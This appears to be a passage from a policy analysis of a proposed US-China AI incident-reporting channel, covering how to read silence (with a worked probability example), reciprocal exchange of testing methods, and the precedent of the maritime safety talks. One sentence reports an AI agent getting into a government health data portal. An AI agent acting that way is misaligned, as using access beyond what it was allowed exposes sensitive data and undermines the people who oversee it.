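| Engineers exchange testing methods, including tests that failed | both governments have studied the danger | whether they want safer models or a look at the rival's work |
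| It knows that an accident has affected the other country and refuses to report it | it puts secrecy or advantage above the joint gain | whether it fears punishment, expects its report to be misused or wants to hide an attack |
| The channel stays silent | very little | whether there was anything to report |

China's silence about AI accidents is easy to misread, because there may have been no accident to report. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Beijing is willing to report accidents, and a 20 per cent chance that a reportable one happens in China in any year. Suppose also that a willing government would report an accident 80 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 10 per cent. A year without a report then has a probability of 84 per cent if Beijing is willing and 98 per cent if it is not, so her estimate that Beijing is willing should fall only from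 50 to about 46 per cent. If she knew that an accident had happened and that Beijing had not reported it, her estimate should fall to about 18 per cent.

Even that larger fall depends on Chinese officials having known about the accident and agreed that it counted. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Until the governments decide what counts, an official might not report an accident because it didn't meet her own threshold. Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A government that withholds a report because it fears a leak has a practical problem, which better procedures might solve.

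Outsiders could list accidents that become public through, for example, company disclosures or statements by third countries, and check whether the US and China had told each other about them. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. If an agent did the same in China, researchers could check whether Washington had warned Beijing before the news came out. A government that reports harmless accidents but hides those that would expose its best models is probably protecting an interest. One that reports nothing until after a few good technical meetings may have misjudged the other side. If Chinese officials shared accident reports with several Western governments but not with Washington, culture would be an unlikely reason.

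Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai called in May for reciprocal exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation and red-teaming, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The American side could test the idea on a small scale by sharing one useful testing method and waiting for a response. If China shared a method of similar value in return, that would be some evidence that each government had been waiting for the other. If China shared nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, since Chinese officials might not have permission to share anything or might have no comparable method.

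Attending meetings is weaker evidence of willingness to cooperate on AI safety than sharing a method. In the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs, China seemed to treat AI partly as a way to stabilize the overall relationship, much like past climate dialogues, while the United States treated it more as risk management. Chinese officials might therefore attend every session to calm relations, or skip one because of an unrelated dispute.

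The reported understanding on military AI will produce the least evidence. Udinmwen notes that no plan for monitoring it has been published, so outsiders could not tell whether both armed forces kept the promise or both broke it. A published military order would help if it defined a "major" operation and named the rank of officer who must approve one.

The two countries' talks on military safety at sea show that useful talks can stop for unrelated reasons. The governments signed the underlying agreement in 1998 to reduce the risk of accidents between their ships and aircraft. The meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Both sides still wanted to avoid collisions during the 20-month break, so an American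 who took it as proof of Chinese indifference to accidents would have been wrong. She could reasonably have concluded, however, that political disputes can interrupt safety talks.

The US and Chinese militaries now hold maritime safety talks twice a year. In November 2026, officers from both countries met in Shanghai and reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A similar yearly review of AI incidents would let each government ask about accidents that the other had not reported. The other government could reply that it didn't know about an accident, that it didn't think the accident counted, or that it won't discuss it. These are different answers, and American and Chinese engineers could check at least the first against the technical record.
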